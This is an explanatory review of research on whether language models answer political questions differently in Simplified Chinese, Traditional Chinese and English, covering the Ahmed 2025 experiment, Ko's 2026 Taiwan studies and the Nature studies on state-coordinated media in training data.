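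Both models answered every question once in each version. GPT-4o then scored the 7,200 answers from 0 to 3 on five signs of Chinese state propaganda, including slogans, choice of sources and the handling of dissent. An answer was labeled "propaganda" if it scored at least 1 on any of them.

| Model | Simplified | Traditional | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82 (6.8%) | 29 (2.4%) | 1 (0.1%) |
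| o3-mini-high | 58 (4.8%) | 19 (1.6%) | 2 (0.2%) |

In both models the label was about three times as common in Simplified as in Traditional. Huang and colleagues report no significance test, but a standard test on their counts gives p < 0.00001 for each model. The o3-mini-high result is more relevant because OpenAI, unlike DeepSeek, does not have to follow Chinese rules. On questions about international relations, 16.7 per cent of o3-mini-high's Simplified answers received the label, compared with 5.6 per cent of its Traditional ones. None of its answers about daily life received the label in either script. GPT-4o also found anti-American bias in 60 of DeepSeek's Simplified answers and 29 of its Traditional ones, but in none of o3-mini-high's answers.

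The main doubt is whether GPT-4o, the judge, scored the two scripts alike. Ahmed and colleagues found a difference between the scripts in GPT-4o itself, and Huang and colleagues do not describe converting the answers to one script before scoring. GPT-4o may therefore be more likely to label text as propaganda when it is in Simplified Chinese. A human annotator checked 60 propaganda judgements for each model and agreed with 93 per cent of them for DeepSeek and 97 per cent for o3-mini-high, but the study doesn't break this down by script. The text also describes a sample with 30 flagged answers per model, while the published statistics fit one with 15, of which the annotator confirmed 12 for DeepSeek and 13 for o3-mini-high.

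The two versions of a question can also differ in wording as well as script, because a language model translating into Simplified may choose mainland vocabulary along with mainland characters. DeepSeek sometimes answered Traditional questions in Simplified, which makes the comparison less clear for that model.

Many political tests of language models cannot show whether answers differ between Simplified and Traditional Chinese, because they use only one script or do not compare the two. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models in Traditional Chinese and English. GPT-4o passed eight in Chinese and ten in English, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed ten in Chinese and eight in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, did not test Simplified Chinese but predicted that it would draw answers closer to Beijing's position.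 According to Fortune (2026), a study in *Nature* also compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English.

### Tests on 2026 models

No one appears to have rerun Ahmed and colleagues' experiment on models released in 2026. The closest study is *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026), which tested Ko's prediction on two recent models with downloadable weights, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt from the American company NVIDIA and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from a Chinese developer. The paper also covers versions that others had edited to stop them refusing, but the results below are for the unedited models.

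Ko used pairs of opposing statements. One statement in each pair fits the position of the Republic of China, Taiwan's government, and the other fits Beijing's. The model had to say whether each was true, in three phrasings, and Ko recorded the probability of a "yes". The score for a pair is:

score = P(yes to Taipei's statement) − P(yes to Beijing's statement)

A score of +1 means the model always sides with Taipei, −1 means it always sides with Beijing, and 0 means it favors neither. Subtracting also cancels out any general tendency to say yes. The Simplified prompts were character-by-character conversions of the Traditional ones, so the wording was the same. Each control pair had one true and one false statement about Japan, New Zealand or South Korea.

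| Model | Statements | Traditional | Simplified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | Taiwan (16 pairs) | +0.58 | +0.05 | 0.53 |
| | Tiananmen, 1989 (3 pairs) | +0.34 | +0.20 | 0.13 |
| | Controls (3 pairs) | +0.96 | +0.94 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Taiwan (16 pairs) | −0.07 | −0.36 | 0.29 |
| | Tiananmen, 1989 (3 pairs) | +0.09 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| | Controls (3 pairs) | +0.94 | +0.92 | 0.02 |

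The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores. The 95 per cent intervals for the Taiwan gap run from 0.35 to 0.73 for Bolt and from 0.21 to 0.37 for Qwen. For the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, Bolt gave "yes" a probability of 91 per cent in Simplified characters and 6 per cent in Traditional. Its average score on the Taiwan statements in English was almost the same as in Traditional (+0.57).

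These results are easier to interpret than the 2025 p-values because they compare the size of the political gap with that of the control gap and don't rely on a classifier to assess the style of an answer. The political gap also persisted when Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and named the People's Republic in full. Both models' answers moved towards Taipei's position in both scripts, but the gaps stayed at 0.49 and 0.24.

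The controls are weaker than they look because they include only three pairs, and the statements are so uncontroversial that both models score close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap. The controls show that the models can read Simplified Chinese well, but not whether script would also matter for other disputed territories. Both models were also heavily compressed to run on a home computer, and neither is a successor to a model that Ahmed and colleagues tested.

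Ko mentions two similar results from 2026. S. N. Hsiao found that rewriting a statement about Taiwan in Simplified characters moved commercial models towards Beijing's position. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, passed all ten questions of a Taiwan sovereignty test in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified. Most of this newer work is about Taiwan, the subject on which writers in the two scripts are most likely to disagree even without censorship.

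## Can censored training data explain the difference?

Ahmed and colleagues propose that models learn from censored text and that, because most of this text is in Simplified characters, it affects answers in Simplified the most. At one point they describe a "strong correlation" between sanitized training text and biased answers. But they had no access to the companies' training data, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can claim about causes. The best evidence for this explanation comes from other researchers, especially six studies published together in *Nature* in 2026.

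### Is censored text in the training data?

Meta used Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages, to train Llama, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the training data of the models in the 2025 experiment, but all three say they used publicly available data, which probably includes Common Crawl. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl for 326 websites known to follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found material from 325 of them.

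This search shows that censored text is present but not how much there is. A site may count even if the archive holds only a few of its pages, and companies usually filter such archives before training on them.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*) searched CulturaX, a cleaned collection built from Common Crawl with about 189 million Chinese documents, to measure how much "state-coordinated media" it contained. The term means news text that the Chinese state has scripted or curated. As examples, the paper used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

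A CulturaX document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. The same test with a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles matched only 0.13 per cent of CulturaX. The share of state-coordinated text was much higher in documents about politics. It ranged from 3.3 to 24 per cent among those naming particular leaders or institutions, but stayed close to the overall rate in documents about football and the weather.

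These figures probably understate the state's influence, because text matching finds what the state added and can't find what censors removed. They also don't compare the scripts. The chain depends on this share being larger in Simplified than in Traditional:

state share = state-influenced documents in a script ÷ all documents in that script

The share is very likely larger in Simplified Chinese, since mainland publishers write in it. But Waight and colleagues searched for leaders and institutions mostly with Simplified keywords, so there is no Traditional figure to compare with their 24 per cent.

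They also looked for signs that commercial models had learned from this text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first half of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and checked whether the models could complete them almost word for word. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The state phrases should have been harder to complete by guessing, because their endings varied more than those of the comparison phrases in a sample of web text.

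### Does such text change a model's answers?

The forerunner of this research was a 2021 study by Yang and Roberts, who both later joined the *Nature* team. They compared word embeddings from Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia. Each set of embeddings was trained on a single encyclopedia, whereas a language model is trained on a huge mixture of text, of which state text is a small part. The encyclopedias also have different writers, so censorship is not the only difference between them.

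Waight and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on three collections of Chinese text, using a fresh copy of the model for each:

- **Scripted news:** newspaper articles traced to government scripts.
- **Non-scripted news:** other articles from the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
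- **General web text:** CulturaX documents of similar length, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated media.

Each collection had 41,517 documents, and each copy of the model trained on up to 64,000 examples drawn from them. The researchers saved a version after every 6,400 examples. They then trained every saved version, and the original model, on the same set of mostly English instructions so that they could answer questions. They asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have judged the new answer more favourable about half the time.

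After training on only 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time. Training on non-scripted news or general web text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted examples answered no and described China as a democracy. The one trained on non-scripted news also answered no but described a hybrid system, and the one trained on general web text still described China as autocratic.

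This comparison is the best causal evidence for the training-data explanation, because the versions differed only in the text added. The effect of the general web text is harder to interpret. It may come from wider censorship, since removing copies of state media does not remove pages whose authors censored themselves. It may also reflect how people in China write about their own country when no one is censoring them.

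The experiment may exaggerate the effect in commercial models. Llama 2's training data contained little other Chinese text, and the new articles were added at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence. But the pattern held when the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model. The experiment tested only the effect of adding state text, while censorship bias, as Ahmed and colleagues define it, also includes the effect of missing text. Testing that would require removing critical articles from a model's training data.

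### Why Traditional Chinese is an imperfect baseline

The extra training was in Simplified Chinese, but it also changed answers in other languages. Waight and colleagues asked the versions trained on scripted news the same questions in seven more languages and scripts. The shift was strongest in Simplified Chinese, followed by Traditional Chinese and Japanese, and was weaker in Korean. The researchers attribute this to shared tokens. Many characters are the same in both Chinese scripts, so what a model learns from one script partly carries over to the other.

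The finding supports part of the proposed chain, since the text had most effect on answers in its own script. It also means that Traditional answers are not free of the influence that the 2025 experiment tried to measure. If nothing else differs between the scripts, then:

measured gap = effect on Simplified answers − effect on Traditional answers

Suppose state text made Simplified answers 30 points more favourable to Beijing on some scale and Traditional answers 20 points more favourable. The gap would be only 10 points, a third of the effect on Simplified. If the effects were equal, the gap would be zero even though both sets of answers had shifted. A comparison of scripts can therefore understate censorship bias or miss it entirely.

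### Chinese and English answers from commercial models

Waight and colleagues next looked for the same pattern in commercial models by comparing their answers in Chinese and English. In their main test, GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing which language the prompt had been in. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time. For the other questions, the figure was 52.8 per cent, no different from guessing.

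The team then used language models to judge answers to a larger set of questions. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude 3 Opus. Correcting the scores against human judgements changed them little. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. A generally warmer tone in Chinese would not explain this difference between countries.

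In 2026 the team repeated the comparison on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and published the results on a page called *Model Audit*. A panel of six models judged the answers. All nine models were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese. Unlike the original study, the rerun left out every question that a model refused in either language. This exclusion most affects the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused more than a fifth of the questions. The difference between languages therefore persisted after the models of 2024, though the companies have released newer models since the rerun.

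These results compare answers to questions in English and in Chinese written in Simplified characters. The team did not ask commercial models the same questions in Traditional characters, so the gap may include differences from English that Simplified and Traditional Chinese share, such as vocabulary or the effects of translation.

### Other explanations

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the models may write less well in Traditional Chinese simply because they learned from less of it. Tokenization, the step that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it, could add to this. Developers build the list of tokens from a sample of text, giving common strings their own tokens. If the sample contains more Simplified than Traditional text, 湾 might be one token and its Traditional form 灣 two or three, which the model has to put together to write the character. A limit of 1,024 tokens per answer,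 as in the 2025 experiment, would then also cut off Traditional answers after fewer characters.

*Characterizing Bias* (Lyu et al., 2025) found differences between the scripts in 11 models on tasks unrelated to politics. One task was to name an object for which mainland and Taiwanese speakers use different words, such as pineapple (菠萝 on the mainland, 鳳梨 in Taiwan). Another was to choose whom to hire from a list of mainland and Taiwanese names. Most models favoured mainland words for the objects but Taiwanese names for the job. The researchers suggest that the amount of training text, tokenization and preferences for particular characters may all contribute. Script can therefore affect answers without any censorship, and the effect does not always favour the mainland.

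The control nouns in the 2025 experiment offer some protection against these explanations, but none against regional differences in political opinion.

The last of the six *Nature* studies provides indirect evidence. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its main language, and asked four models about each country in that language and in English. The models favoured a country in its own language mainly where press freedom was low. For the freest countries, the answers were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly less so in the local one. If patriotic writing explained the pattern, models should favour a country in its own language whether or not its press is free, so the result counts against patriotism as a general explanation. But it is only a correlation, and countries with a free press differ from others in many ways.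 It also doesn't show how much of the gap between the two Chinese scripts comes from real disagreement between Taiwan and the mainland.

Safety training, which comes after pretraining, could also produce a gap, as Ahmed and colleagues suggest it did for refusals. In the Llama experiment, the scripted news had a smaller effect on Chinese answers when Waight and colleagues translated the instructions used after pretraining into Chinese, which gives some support to the idea that later training matters. Two models pretrained on the same censored text could therefore have different gaps because their developers trained them differently afterwards.

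A developer's choices can also matter more than the language of the question. Pan and Xu's *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026) found a wider gap between Chinese and foreign models than between languages. The 2026 rerun of the *Nature* study also supports this. The panel judged DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers more favourable to China than its English ones in only 59 per cent of comparisons, because the English answers were already strongly favourable.

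*Cross-Model Audit*, a companion page to the rerun, therefore puts every model on one scale in both languages. It uses the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each competitor a strength based on its wins and losses:

P(A beats B) = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

According to *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro would give the answer more favourable to China about 98 per cent of the time when compared with an average model, or odds of about 40 to 1. Chinese developers must follow political rules and may also train on more mainland text, so comparing companies can't separate the effects of the rules from those of the training data. Censored training data could still explain the smaller gaps within American models.

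### Advice to users and developers

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the difference matters more to users than its cause. They advise users to bear censorship bias in mind, especially when asking about sensitive subjects in a language used mainly where censorship is heavy. They also suggest choosing smaller models, which they found less affected than larger ones, and note that Anthropic's models seemed the least affected.

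The advice about particular models has weak support. In the paper's summary table, the larger model has one more positive result out of eight than the smaller one for OpenAI (GPT-4o has six, GPT-4o Mini five) and Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet has five, Haiku four), but one fewer for Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro has four, Flash five). Anthropic's two models have nine positive results in total, as do Google's, while Llama has the fewest of any model, with three. The *Nature* results fit the advice on size better, since the larger model from each company was more favourable to China in Chinese. But Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, had the largest gap in that comparison. A smaller model is also likely to know less about the subject, which is a serious drawback when the benefit is uncertain.

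Ahmed and colleagues recommend that developers remove sanitized content from training data, work to reduce censorship bias, make models behave consistently across languages, and publish more about their data and methods. Removing the content would be difficult. Only about 12 per cent of the matching documents Waight and colleagues found came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of them. Removing everything written under censorship would take out much of the Simplified Chinese web, including articles on cooking and chemistry. Filtering also can't restore what censors deleted, so adding uncensored Chinese text may work better.

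Waight and colleagues point out that a company could make a model's answers consistent across languages without removing the influence of state media on them, for example by secretly translating each question. Users would then get the same answer in every language but lose the easiest way of noticing a slant.

Ahmed and colleagues worry most about the Chinese diaspora, which they describe as the largest in the world. Its members mostly read Chinese-language news from outlets outside the mainland. If they choose chatbots the same way, they will use foreign models in Chinese and may assume these are free of Beijing's influence. Many are political asylum seekers, who could unknowingly be exposed again to the information controls they fled.

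The researchers present this as a hypothesis and know of no study of how the diaspora uses chatbots. The risk also depends on which script people use, since many Chinese speakers abroad write in Traditional characters, and on whether they check a chatbot's answers against the news they already read. The 2025 experiment measured only the models' answers, not their effect on readers.
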